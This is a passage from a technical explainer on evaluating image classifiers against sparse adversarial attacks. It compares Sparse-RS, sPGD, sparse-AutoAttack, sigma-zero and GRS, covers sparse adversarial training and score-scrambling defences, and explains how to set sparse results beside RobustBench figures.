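Training directly on sparse changes requires an attack that works in very few steps, and Sparse-RS is too slow. Zhong and Liu report that its results deteriorate sharply below about 100 iterations, and that training with 20 iterations gave trivial robustness. They instead used their own attack, sPGD, which stores the positions and colours of the changed pixels separately and improves both with gradients.

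Their two training methods use different losses. sAT minimises the ordinary classification loss on attacked images. sTRADES uses the loss from an earlier method, TRADES, which rewards correct answers on clean images and penalises differences between the model's outputs on a clean image and its attacked copy. Both methods run sPGD for 20 steps per batch and let it change more pixels than in testing. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the budget was 1,200 pixels in training and 200 in testing.

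The next table gives robust accuracy under sAA on CIFAR-10. The sparse-trained rows use a separate model for each pixel budget.

| Training | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$, four models | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| $\ell_2$, four models | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| $\ell_1$, two models | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
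| Sparse, with PGD₀, two models | 13.9–15.1% | 5.6–7.1% | 2.4–4.5% |
| sAT | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

Among models not trained on sparse changes, the $\ell_1$-trained ones do best. Zhong and Liu give two reasons: the $\ell_1$ norm is the tightest convex relaxation of the $\ell_0$ norm, and $\ell_1$ attacks tend to produce fairly sparse changes. But the two $\ell_1$-trained models have lower clean accuracy (76.2% and 80.7%) than sTRADES at 20 pixels (89.8%).

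The models in the PGD₀ row were trained on sparse perturbations, yet they did worse than models trained on small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. PGD₀ is a weak attack, and the models learned to resist only the perturbations it could find.

### Patches can break a model that resists scattered pixels

sAT and sTRADES learned from scattered pixels, and Zhong and Liu also attacked such models with patches. On 500 ImageNet-100 images, the sAT model kept a robust accuracy of 61.2% against 200 scattered pixels. Against two 10-by-10 patches, it kept 10.0%.

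Two such patches cover at most 200 pixels, so every successful patch attack is also a valid attack with k = 200. If both tests used the same model and images, as the identical clean accuracy of 86.2% suggests, the model's robust accuracy at k = 200 is at most 10.0%. In that case, the scattered-pixel attacks missed adversarial examples within the 200-pixel limit for at least 51% of the images. Even the black-box patch search, an extended version of Sparse-RS, reduced robust accuracy to 27.8%.

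On CIFAR-10, sTRADES was also more vulnerable to patches than to scattered pixels. It kept 61.7% accuracy against 20 scattered pixels and 46.7% against two 3-by-3 patches, which cover at most 18 pixels. On the undefended ImageNet-100 model, scattered pixels were the stronger attack, as is usual, reducing accuracy to 0.0% compared with 4.0% for patches.

A random search over scattered pixels will almost never produce a solid block, and a model trained on sparse changes has learned to withstand the arrangements that the search does produce. Anyone testing such a model should therefore run patch attacks too, and count an image as broken at k pixels if a patch of k or fewer pixels breaks it.

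### Training with one step instead of twenty

sAT and sTRADES require a lot of computation because they run 20 attack steps per batch. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) cut the number to one. With attacks limited to 20 pixels, robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

The sAT failure is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist only the weak attack it trains on. One such model correctly classified 77.5% of clean images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, but none under sAA. Under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits, the size of the changes usually causes this overfitting. Zhong and colleagues tested whether the same was true here by scaling down the one-step changes by various amounts. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so the attack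 was choosing the wrong pixels, and rescaling its colour changes would not have helped.

Allowing more pixels in training somewhat improves the choice of positions but destabilises training. At 120 pixels, clean accuracy fell to 32.5%.

Zhong and colleagues trace part of the problem to a rough loss surface. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the model's weights before and after an update, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ the worst changes to an image under each. They show that the gradients $g$ of the training loss satisfy

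$$\|g(\theta_1) - g(\theta_2)\| \le A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + C\,\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + D,$$

where A, C and D are constants of the network. The middle term can stay large however small the update is, because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst 20 pixels to different places. Two such changes can lie 11 apart in Euclidean distance on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with at most 3.5 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and 1 under the $\ell_2$ limit. This is only an upper bound, so it allows a rough surface without proving one, but their experiments also found the sparse case rougher.

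Their remedy, Fast-LS-$\ell_0$, smooths the loss by replacing labels such as "100% cat" with softer ones that leave some probability for other classes, and by adding a trade-off loss like that of TRADES. They report that this prevents catastrophic overfitting and greatly narrows the gap to 20-step training.

### Query budgets on robust models

A query budget that is large enough for an ordinary network can be too small for an adversarially trained one. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving after 10,000 iterations. Sparse-RS also has a setting that controls how many pixels it swaps at first. They raised it to 0.8 and report better results than with the original values.

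Two tests of an $\ell_1$-trained model called Fast-EG-$\ell_1$ show the effect. Vo and colleagues found that 59.4% of its correct answers survived Sparse-RS with 16 pixels and 500 queries. Zhong and Liu's figures imply that about 46% survived with 15 pixels and 10,000 queries. Together, the larger budget and the new setting led to many more misclassified images, even though the attack changed one fewer pixel.

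### Margin or cross-entropy

Published evaluations also use different losses. Croce and colleagues use the margin loss for untargeted Sparse-RS, and Vo and colleagues follow them. Zhong and Liu use cross-entropy for every attack in sAA, including Sparse-RS. Results reported as "Sparse-RS" in two papers can therefore come from different searches, even on the same model.

In an untargeted attack, the cross-entropy loss is used to lower the probability of the correct class, which depends on the scores of all the incorrect classes, while the margin loss uses only the highest of those scores. Cross-entropy can therefore favor a swap that slightly raises the scores of hundreds of ImageNet classes without bringing any of them near the top. It can also favor a swap that raises the second-highest incorrect class, which may later become the highest, even though that swap leaves the margin unchanged.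 The two losses mostly agree when one incorrect class scores far above the others, and they disagree more when the scores are close.

Neither loss is clearly better for random search on robust models. Running both on a hundred images outside the test set, with the same seeds and budgets, is a quick way to choose. An evaluator who wants the lowest robust accuracy can run both on the test images and count the queries used by both.

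### The scale of the scores

Multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant never changes the predicted class. It can change which swaps an attack accepts. Suppose a classifier knows only three classes, and the attack has to choose between two altered versions of the cat photograph:

- Version A scores 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −4 for "frog".
- Version B scores 4 for "cat", 2.8 for "dog" and 2.8 for "frog".

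The table shows these scores multiplied by 1, 2 and 4. The probability margin is the probability of "cat" minus the probability of the most likely other class. The lower number in each pair is better for the attack.

| Scale | Margin of scores, A; B | Probability margin, A; B | Probability of "cat", A; B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0; 1.2 | 46.2%; 43.6% | 73.1%; 62.4% |
| 2 | 2.0; 2.4 | 76.2%; 77.0% | 88.1%; 84.6% |
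| 4 | 4.0; 4.8 | 96.4%; 97.6% | 98.2%; 98.4% |

The margin of the raw scores favours A at every scale. The probability margin favours B at first, then A from scale 2. Cross-entropy, which follows the last column, switches from B to A only at scale 4. All three agree at large scales because only the strongest rival has much effect there.

This matters because developers often rescale scores to improve calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the scores by one constant, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If Sparse-RS used the margin of raw scores, it would make the same decisions before and after this correction, given the same random numbers. Its decisions might change if it used cross-entropy, and so could the measured robust accuracy.

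Vo and colleagues define the scores in BruSLeAttack as probabilities, so its margin, as written, is a probability margin. An evaluator can recover the raw margin by taking logarithms, because

$$\log p_{\text{cat}} - \log p_{\text{dog}} = f_{\text{cat}} - f_{\text{dog}}.$$

That works only if the probabilities are precise enough. At scale 4, the probability of "cat" is 98% for both versions when rounded to the nearest per cent, so they tie. At scale 20, the probability is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic stores it as exactly 1 for both.

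Sparse-RS rejects a swap that leaves the loss unchanged, so it can stall on a plateau and miss real improvements. BruSLeAttack also rejects these ties, but records each one as a failed removal, which gives the restored pixels more weight without any evidence. Logging the share of swaps that tie exactly is an easy way to detect the problem.

### Defences that disturb the answers

In the ImageNet table, Random Noise Defense looks about as good as $\ell_2$ training when the attack changes 20 pixels. At 100 pixels, it is well behind under BruSLeAttack, with 42.6% compared to 66.4% for $\ell_2$ training.

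BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS is also much larger here, between 5.8 and 14.2 points. This may be because BruSLeAttack's weights combine evidence from many rounds, which averages out some of the noise, while Sparse-RS stores only the loss of its current image.

Some of these images may have been misclassified only because of noise in the model's answers, so each final image needs to be queried again. The answer that ended the run can't be counted among these new queries, because the attack stopped there only because that answer was wrong. Submitting the unmodified image 5,000 times is a useful control, since it shows how many successes the noise produces without any search.

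*Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the scores by a random positive factor. This keeps the predicted class, so the randomness can't produce lucky successes, but it misleads the search. If a swap lowers the true margin from 1.0 to 0.8 but the factor doubles, the measured margin rises from 1.0 to 1.6 and the attack rejects a good swap. The paper tests the defence against six attacks, including BruSLeAttack, and reports better overall protection than earlier randomised defences, with no loss of accuracy.

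Averaging out the random factor takes extra queries. An attacker who receives precise scores for every class could also try dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which cancels the random factor. For example, version A above gives 1/8 at scale 1 and 2/16 at scale 2. This needs no extra queries, but it changes the loss that the search minimises, so it might work less well than the true margin.

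Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that determined attackers can average out any randomised defence. Their defence is deterministic. For each query, it returns slightly altered probabilities that keep the top class but whose gradient points away from the true gradient, so that a random search accepts bad moves and rejects good ones. The supporting theory assumes smooth losses and relies on gradients, which describe small moves. Changing a pixel from pale fur to black is a large move, so the theory applies less to sparse attacks than to faint changes across the whole image.

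Random scaling and gradient confusion don't change the predicted class, so the same altered images fool the model with or without the defence. Either defence leaves worst-case robust accuracy unchanged and can only raise the number of queries an attack needs. An evaluator who owns the model can attack it with the defence switched off, and every success will still hold when the defence is back on. Label-only attacks such as SparseEvo don't need this step because they never use the scores. For input noise, the evaluator can also attack the noise-free network, but then has to confirm each success on the noisy model.

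## Checking a black-box result against attacks that use gradients

When Sparse-RS fails on an image after 10,000 queries, either no change of k pixels fools the model or the search has missed one, and the query log looks the same in both cases. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives an idea of how often the search misses one. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with the DM method under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, Sparse-RS could change 20 pixels and left 5.8% of test images correctly classified. Adding three runs of gradient-based attacks on the same images reduced that to 2.6%, so more than half of the images that survived Sparse-RS were not robust.

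An evaluator who has the model's weights can check a black-box result in four steps:

1. Raise the query budget and see whether the attack breaks more images.
2. Repeat the attack on the surviving images with new random seeds.
3. Run gradient-based attacks with the same pixel budget.
4. Count an image as broken if any of these runs broke it.

Steps 1 and 2 need no new software, but they only run the same search for longer. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving after 10,000 iterations, but did not go further because of the computation required. Even a flat curve would be weak evidence of robustness, since a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on an image that no single swap improves.

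Running an attack again with a new seed may help more than running it longer. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests this on 13 CIFAR-10 settings with an early version of GRS, the gradient-based attack it introduces. Two runs of 10,000 steps broke more images than one run of 23,000 steps in nine settings, fewer in three and the same number in one. The longer run was better on sAT and sTRADES, the two models trained on sparse changes. Most of the differences were below one point. The test used GRS, so Sparse-RS might behave differently.

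A successful gradient attack in step 3 proves that an adversarial example exists for that image within the pixel budget, but not that an attacker with only N queries would find it. The evaluator therefore reports both the black-box attack's success rate within N queries and the robust accuracy from the union in step 4. Taking the union can only lower the measured robust accuracy, which is still an upper bound on the true value.

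### How Sparse-PGD searches

Sparse-PGD, or sPGD, is the gradient attack of Zhong and Liu. It stores a colour change for every pixel of the image and a separate mask that selects k of them:

$$\delta = p \odot m,$$

where $p$ holds the colour changes, $m$ is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Gradients cannot adjust a list of zeros and ones directly, so sPGD gives each pixel a continuous score and selects the k pixels with the highest scores.

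Suppose k is 2 and four pixels of the cat image have scores of 1.5 (A), 0.4 (B), 0.3 (C) and −1.0 (D). The attack changes A and B. A gradient step then lowers B to 0.2 and raises C to 0.6, so the attack now changes A and C. A smaller step could have left the selection unchanged. If the selection stays the same for three steps in a row, sPGD draws new random scores for all pixels.

A pixel's score rises when the gradient predicts that changing the pixel to its stored colour would help the attack. Each step also changes the stored colours by 0.25 per channel in the direction the gradient indicates, so a channel can go from 0 to 1 in four steps.

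sPGD can update colours with either the projected or the unprojected gradient. The projected version updates only the k selected pixels, which is consistent with the image sPGD has just tested. The unprojected version updates every pixel, so a pixel selected later already has a colour suited to the attack. Its formula also multiplies each pixel's gradient by a weight between 0 and 1, the sigmoid of the pixel's score. In practice these weights have no effect, because they are always positive and the update uses only the gradient's sign.

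Zhong and Liu added the parts of their attack one at a time on an $\ell_1$-trained CIFAR-10 model with k = 20. They started from PGD₀ without restarts, which left 49.4% of images correctly classified. Separating colours from positions weakened the attack, raising the figure to 58.0%. Continuous scores then lowered it to 33.9%, and random redraws lowered it to 18.1%. The redraws matter about as much here as using the gradient to choose positions.

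Unlike Sparse-RS, sPGD moves to each new image whether or not it is better than the last.

### Sparse-AutoAttack

Neither version of sPGD is stronger on every model, and on some models Sparse-RS beats both. Zhong and Liu therefore combined all three in sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). It runs sPGD with the unprojected gradient, then sPGD with the projected gradient, then Sparse-RS. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 iterations, and only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

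This order saves a lot of time on weak models and almost none on strong ones. On 1,000 images with sTRADES, the three attacks took 45, 42 and 59 minutes when run separately, and the ensemble took 148. The first two attacks failed on most of the images, so Sparse-RS processed nearly as many as it would have alone.

### σ-zero and the smallest change

A fixed-budget attack looks for any change within k. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, instead look for the smallest change that fools the model. Their attack, also called σ-zero, replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has a gradient:

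$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

The approximation counts a change of 0.5 as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. It tends to leave many tiny changes, so at each step the attack also sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image fools the model and falls while it does not.

σ-zero counts channel values, not pixels. By that count, with all attacks limited to the same k, it did best in 17 of 18 comparisons with sPGD, Sparse-RS and PGD₀. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts pixels and finds it much weaker. With k = 20, it left 19–37% of images unbroken on nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, compared with 5–14% for sparse-AutoAttack. The two results can both be right, because the limits differ. The second test also let σ-zero minimise channel values and checked the pixel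 count afterwards, so the attack was not working towards the limit that decided its success.

The same paper tests GreedyPixel with a fixed pixel budget. Wang and colleagues had let the attack work down its pixel ranking until it succeeded, but this test stopped it after the first k pixels. The ranking used the target model's own gradients. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with k = 10, GreedyPixel failed on 36.8% of images, against 0.1% for Sparse-RS. The cut-off is strict, since the attack may have left some of those ten pixels unchanged, but GreedyPixel's near-perfect success rates clearly depended on having more pixels to try.

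### GRS: the gradient suggests a swap and the loss decides

GRS, short for Gradient-guided Random Search, keeps the acceptance rule of Sparse-RS and uses gradients to choose the swaps. The design starts from a limit on how far a gradient can mislead. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the margin at pixel $i$, $v$ a change to that pixel's colour, and $\Delta m$ the true change in the margin. Then

$$\left|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v \rangle\right| \le \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|^2}{2} \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2},$$

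where $C$ is the number of colour channels and $\lambda_i$ limits how quickly the gradient changes with the pixel's colour. The possible error grows with the square of the change. For a switch from black to white it is about 1,000 times larger than for a shift of 8/255 in each channel, the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit.

Measurements on real networks show these errors. On one adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-18, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* looked at the 0.1% of unchanged pixels with the largest predicted benefit. The gradient predicted that changing one of them would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but the change raised it by 0.020.

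GRS starts from k random pixels with random colours and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Choose some of the changed pixels to restore, strongly favouring those that seem to contribute least.
3. Choose the same number of unchanged pixels, slightly favouring those with a large predicted benefit, and give each the corner colour that the gradient's sign indicates.
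4. Query the model and keep the new image only if the margin falls.
5. After a failed swap, avoid all the pixels just tried until a later swap succeeds or too few untried pixels remain.

For example, a pale pixel of the cat's fur might have red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with a margin gradient of −1, 2 and 0.5. Raising red and lowering green and blue should all reduce the margin, so GRS would make the pixel pure red. The predicted benefit is 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.05. This number affects how likely GRS is to pick the pixel, but not whether it keeps the change.

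GRS chooses pixels at random, with weights based on its predictions. It rescales each set of predictions to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then gives a pixel with rescaled value $z$ the weight $e^{z/T}$. The temperature $T$ is 4 for pixels to add and 1 for pixels to restore. A pixel whose prediction is one standard deviation higher than another's is therefore 1.3 times as likely to be added or 2.7 times as likely to be restored.

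Choosing which changed pixels to restore can follow the gradient more closely than choosing which to add, because the predictions for restoring are better. On four adversarially trained ImageNet models, the predicted and true rankings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a changed pixel and only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding a new one. A high temperature also limits the harm from a useless ranking. If the predictions follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to which additions help, a temperature of 4 lowers the chance of an accepted addition by at most 3%, compared with up to 39% at a temperature of 1.

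### Results on 18 settings

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the attacks in 13 CIFAR-10 settings and on five ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 settings cover 12 models, with the undefended one tested at two pixel budgets. Every attack had 10,000 steps or queries per image, and each test used 1,000 or 2,000 images. The table shows seven of the 18 settings. It gives robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The last column counts an image as broken if either sparse-AutoAttack or GRS broke it.

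| Model | k | Sparse-RS | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | sAA | GRS | sAA and GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DM, $\ell_\infty$ | 20 | 5.8% | 8.7% | 14.2% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PORT, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 10.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 35.2% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 61.4% | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
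| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 21.9% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, Wong ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ | 50 | 9.3% | 10.6% | 12.7% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| ImageNet, XCiT, $\ell_\infty$ | 50 | 40.3% | 30.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

On the nine RobustBench CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy under Sparse-RS was between 5.8% and 18.2%. It was 3.2 to 8.9 points lower on each model when an image counted as broken if either sparse-AutoAttack or GRS succeeded. So between 39% and 64% of the images that Sparse-RS failed to break had an adversarial example within the same 20-pixel limit. On most of these models, an evaluator who ran only Sparse-RS would have reported about twice the robust accuracy found with the other two attacks combined.

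GRS was within one point of the ensemble, or ahead of it, in 17 of the 18 settings. The two still fail on different images. Of 1,000 images tested on the ImageNet XCiT, GRS broke 50 that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 30 that GRS missed.

The table's figures for the older attacks (Sparse-RS, both versions of sPGD and sparse-AutoAttack) on the four CIFAR-10 models are within 1.2 points of those Zhong and Liu reported earlier. Both papers used the same programs, so the agreement shows that the runs are repeatable but doesn't rule out an error in the code.

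### Why Sparse-RS wins on sTRADES

On sTRADES, Sparse-RS beats both versions of sPGD by at least 19 points, although sPGD has more information. This is the usual warning sign of gradient masking.

The measurements support that explanation. On both sTRADES and sAT, the pixels that the gradient ranks highest tend to be worse choices than those it ranks lowest. The gradient picks the best of the eight corner colours 11–13% of the time, about as often as a random guess would (12.5%). Both models were trained to resist sPGD, and one way to resist it is to have gradients that point to the wrong pixels.

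Bad predictions would only slow down a search that checks whether each step helped, but they do more damage to sPGD because it never checks. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* switched off the acceptance rule of GRS, robust accuracy on sTRADES rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, slightly above the figures for sPGD. The acceptance rule therefore accounts for most of the difference between GRS and sPGD.

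It is less clear why GRS beats Sparse-RS on sTRADES by 3.4 points. None of the measurements of single moves favours the gradient there, and the paper leaves the question open. Part of the answer may be the rule against retrying pixels, which doesn't depend on the gradient being right. Without that rule, GRS left 62.0% of images unbroken, about the same as Sparse-RS. The gradient may also become more useful after the first 1,000 steps, where the measurements were taken.

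### Why sPGD wins on XCiT

On the ImageNet XCiT, the ranking is reversed. Projected sPGD leads by about ten points with k = 50 and about 18 points with k = 100. The figures for k = 100 are 34.0% for Sparse-RS and 15.9% for projected sPGD.

Image size is part of the reason. At any point, Sparse-RS could add any of 50,126 unchanged pixels in any of eight colours, which gives about 401,000 possibilities. With 10,000 queries, it can try only a small fraction of them. But image size is not the whole reason, because Sparse-RS does better than sPGD on the Wong ResNet-50, which takes images of the same size.

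The gradient is more useful for choosing swaps on XCiT than on the Wong network, so choosing them at random is a greater disadvantage on XCiT. On XCiT, swaps chosen with the gradient's help lowered the margin 4.3 times as often as random swaps early in the search, and 1.6 times as often just before step 1,000. On the Wong network, these ratios were 1.2 and 0.6.

On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and true rankings for removing a pixel was at least 0.36 on the five models where sPGD beat Sparse-RS and at most 0.25 on the seven where it lost. The pattern fails on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.63 on XCiT, where sPGD won, and 0.64 on the Wong network, where it lost. An evaluator therefore can't use this correlation alone to decide which attack to skip.

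In separate tests, Cinà and colleagues also found that gradients give an advantage on ImageNet, though their threat model was different. They allowed changes to 100 channel values and gave sPGD 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries. On an adversarially trained vision transformer, the success rate was 45.9% for Sparse-RS and about 66% for both versions of sPGD. Both versions also had higher success rates than Sparse-RS on the other three ImageNet networks in the comparison.

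### Forward-pass units are not queries

The attacks in these comparisons do different amounts of work per step. Sparse-RS needs one forward pass to get the scores. sPGD and GRS also need a backward pass to get the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two, so a step costs three. Cinà and colleagues count each pass as one and call the total "queries". Neither is a count of the images submitted, so the same runs can have three different totals:

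| Attack, 10,000 steps per run | Images submitted | Forward plus backward passes | Forward-pass units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One sPGD run | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| GRS | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack, at most | 30,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |

Forward-pass units measure computation for someone who owns the model. They don't measure what an outside attacker would need, because a remote classifier returns scores but no gradient. The attacker could estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time, but that takes 3,072 extra queries per step on CIFAR-10. Ten thousand steps of GRS would then need about 31 million queries instead of 30,000. GRS and sPGD therefore don't belong on a plot of success against queries with Sparse-RS.

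The units matter when judging the comparison on XCiT, because Sparse-RS had a third of the computation that sPGD and GRS had. Part of its deficit there might disappear with 30,000 queries, which the paper did not test. On sTRADES and sAT, Sparse-RS beat each sPGD run even with less computation.

The units also predict running time poorly. In tests on three CIFAR-10 models, the official Sparse-RS program took 277–423 seconds per 1,000 images, while projected sPGD took 117–172 seconds and GRS 138–166. Based on units alone, Sparse-RS should have taken about a third as long as either of the other two. The full ensemble took 3.7 to 5.0 times as long as GRS, assuming that every member runs on every image.

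In normal use, the ensemble skips images it has already broken, so the amount of computation depends on the model. On the PORT model in the table, the second attack runs on only 5.8% of images and the third on 4.9%. The ensemble therefore needs little more computation on average than one sPGD run, or about the same as GRS. The reduction from seven units to three applies only to images that survive every attack, which are common on sTRADES and rare on PORT.

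### Where the ensemble still wins

GRS also fails most clearly on the PORT model. Of 2,000 images, the ensemble broke 50 that GRS missed, and GRS broke 15 that the ensemble missed. More computation did not close the gap. When the early version of GRS ran for 23,000 steps to match the ensemble's maximum computation, it left 5.6% of images unbroken, compared with 4.7% for the ensemble. This longer run was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight of the other 12 CIFAR-10 settings and level with it in the remaining four.

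The other clear case is the ensemble's 0.6-point lead on the undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with k = 100. The paper adds that its error limits help explain the results but can't predict them, because it never estimates $\lambda_i$ and real networks are only piecewise smooth.

The evidence for GRS comes from the paper that introduces it, which states that the code and the result for every image will be released. Until other groups have tested GRS, it is safer to add it to sparse-AutoAttack than to use it as a replacement. Adding it cannot raise the measured robust accuracy, and on the PORT model the two attacks together lowered that accuracy to 3.9%, below the result of either attack alone.

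An evaluator without the target's weights cannot run any of these gradient attacks on it, but can partly check the result by running them on a similar model and submitting the final images to the target, which takes one query per image. Zhong and Liu tried this between two undefended CIFAR-10 networks with k = 20. Images that sPGD made on a VGG11 fooled a ResNet-18 40–44% of the time, compared with 28% for images made by Sparse-RS. The setup must have been weaker than in their main test, because the images fooled even the network used to make them only 33–65% of the time. If a transferred image fools the target, the target is not robust on that image, but a failed transfer is little evidence that it is robust.

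## Setting a sparse result beside a leaderboard figure

Many adversarially trained models already have a published robust accuracy. RobustBench lists one small CIFAR-10 network, the Gowal PreActResNet-18, at 58.50%. Against sparse-AutoAttack with a 20-pixel limit, the same network's robust accuracy is 6.3%. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy over all test images, but they come from different attacks, perturbation limits and image samples. An evaluator can remove some of these differences and has to report the rest.

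### How RobustBench arrives at a figure

Each RobustBench leaderboard has a fixed dataset, norm and perturbation limit. CIFAR-100 has the same limits as CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the $\ell_\infty$ limit is 4/255, and the 2021 paper has no $\ell_2$ leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. Croce and colleagues' published evaluation command for ImageNet uses 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

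The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

1. **APGD with cross-entropy** is a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size.
2. **APGD with the difference of logits ratio** uses the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat photograph, with scores of 4, 3 and 0, this is 1/4. Doubling every score gives 2/8, so rescaling the scores does not affect the loss.
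3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, and succeeds if that change is within the limit.
4. **Square Attack** is the black-box member, a random search with 5,000 queries per image.

The 5,000-query limit applies only to the last attack. The three gradient attacks before it have already made the model misclassify most of the vulnerable images, so the listed figure is not the model's accuracy against an attacker with 5,000 queries.

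Croce and colleagues accept a model onto their leaderboard only if its gradients are generally nonzero, it always produces the same output for the same image, and it runs no optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without being much more robust. Random Noise Defense breaks the second rule and the ABS digit classifiers break the third, so neither qualifies.

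AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks finish. In 2021, this flagged one model on the leaderboard. The same threshold would be useless for pixel budgets because it would flag most models. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, adding Sparse-RS to two sPGD runs lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points in at least ten of 13 CIFAR-10 settings.

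A new leaderboard entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, so that the maintainers can run the evaluation themselves. They may temporarily list a result without weights, but they mark it as unverified. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy from AutoAttack or any outside evaluation. A figure in that column can fall when someone submits a stronger attack, so a comparison should give the column and the date.

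In 2021, Croce and colleagues named $\ell_0$ limits and patches as candidates for future leaderboards. In November 2025, the description of the RobustBench website still listed only $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and common corruptions. Checking the live site before publishing a sparse result will show whether a leaderboard for sparse attacks has been added. If not, the evaluator has to build the comparison.

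### Reproduce the listed figure first

The safest comparison runs both attacks on the same copy of the model and the same images:

1. Load the weights through the RobustBench library, giving the model's ID, the dataset and the norm. The norm matters because one ID can cover two models. Engstrom2019Robustness, for example, has separate CIFAR-10 weights for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$.
2. Submit images with values between 0 and 1, and leave any further normalisation to the loaded model.
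3. Measure clean accuracy and compare it with the listed value.
4. Run AutoAttack at the listed limit and compare the robust accuracy.
5. Run the sparse attack on the same images. Count every image that the model misclassified at the start as a failure, and report the result over all images.
6. Save the outcome of both attacks for each image.

Mistakes in normalisation can make a model look robust to sparse attacks. Many networks normalise each channel value by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, black becomes −2 and white becomes 2. If a sparse attack used 0 and 1 as its extremes on the normalised values, it could only set channels to 0.5 or 0.75 of full brightness. The attack would be much weaker than intended, because sparse attacks depend heavily on extreme colours.

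On ImageNet, the attack should change pixels after the image has been resized and cropped. Otherwise, resizing could blend a changed pixel with its neighbours, or cropping could remove it. The report should also state the image size, because 50 pixels are 0.10% of a 224-by-224 image but 0.06% of a 299-by-299 one.

Clean accuracy on the full test set should match the listed value almost exactly, because measuring it involves no random search. AutoAttack's result can vary slightly between runs because the attack makes random choices.

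A small subset of images may give a result very different from the leaderboard figure even when the evaluation runs correctly. In a tutorial, Croce and colleagues run only the two APGD attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images against the model Carmon2019Unlabeled. The model classifies 46 images correctly. The first attack breaks 19 of them and the second breaks one of the remaining 27, which leaves 26 of the 50 still correct, or 52%. The listed figure for this model under all four AutoAttack attacks is 59.53%. The margin of error with 50 images is about 14 points, so chance could easily explain why two attacks gave a lower accuracy than four. An evaluator who ran a sparse attack on these 50 images should compare its result with AutoAttack's result on the same 50.

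Saving the outcomes also lets the evaluator count the images that survive both attacks. Suppose 585 of 1,000 images survive AutoAttack and 63 survive the sparse attack. From these totals alone, the number that survive both could be anything from 0 to 63. That number divided by 1,000 is the model's measured robust accuracy against an attacker who can choose either kind of change.

### Converting the denominator

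Sparse-attack papers often report the share of initially correct images that survive, while RobustBench reports the share of all images. If C is clean accuracy and S is the share of initially correct images that survive, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times S.$$

For the $\ell_\infty$- and $\ell_2$-trained ImageNet models that Vo and colleagues attacked with about 100 pixels, this gives

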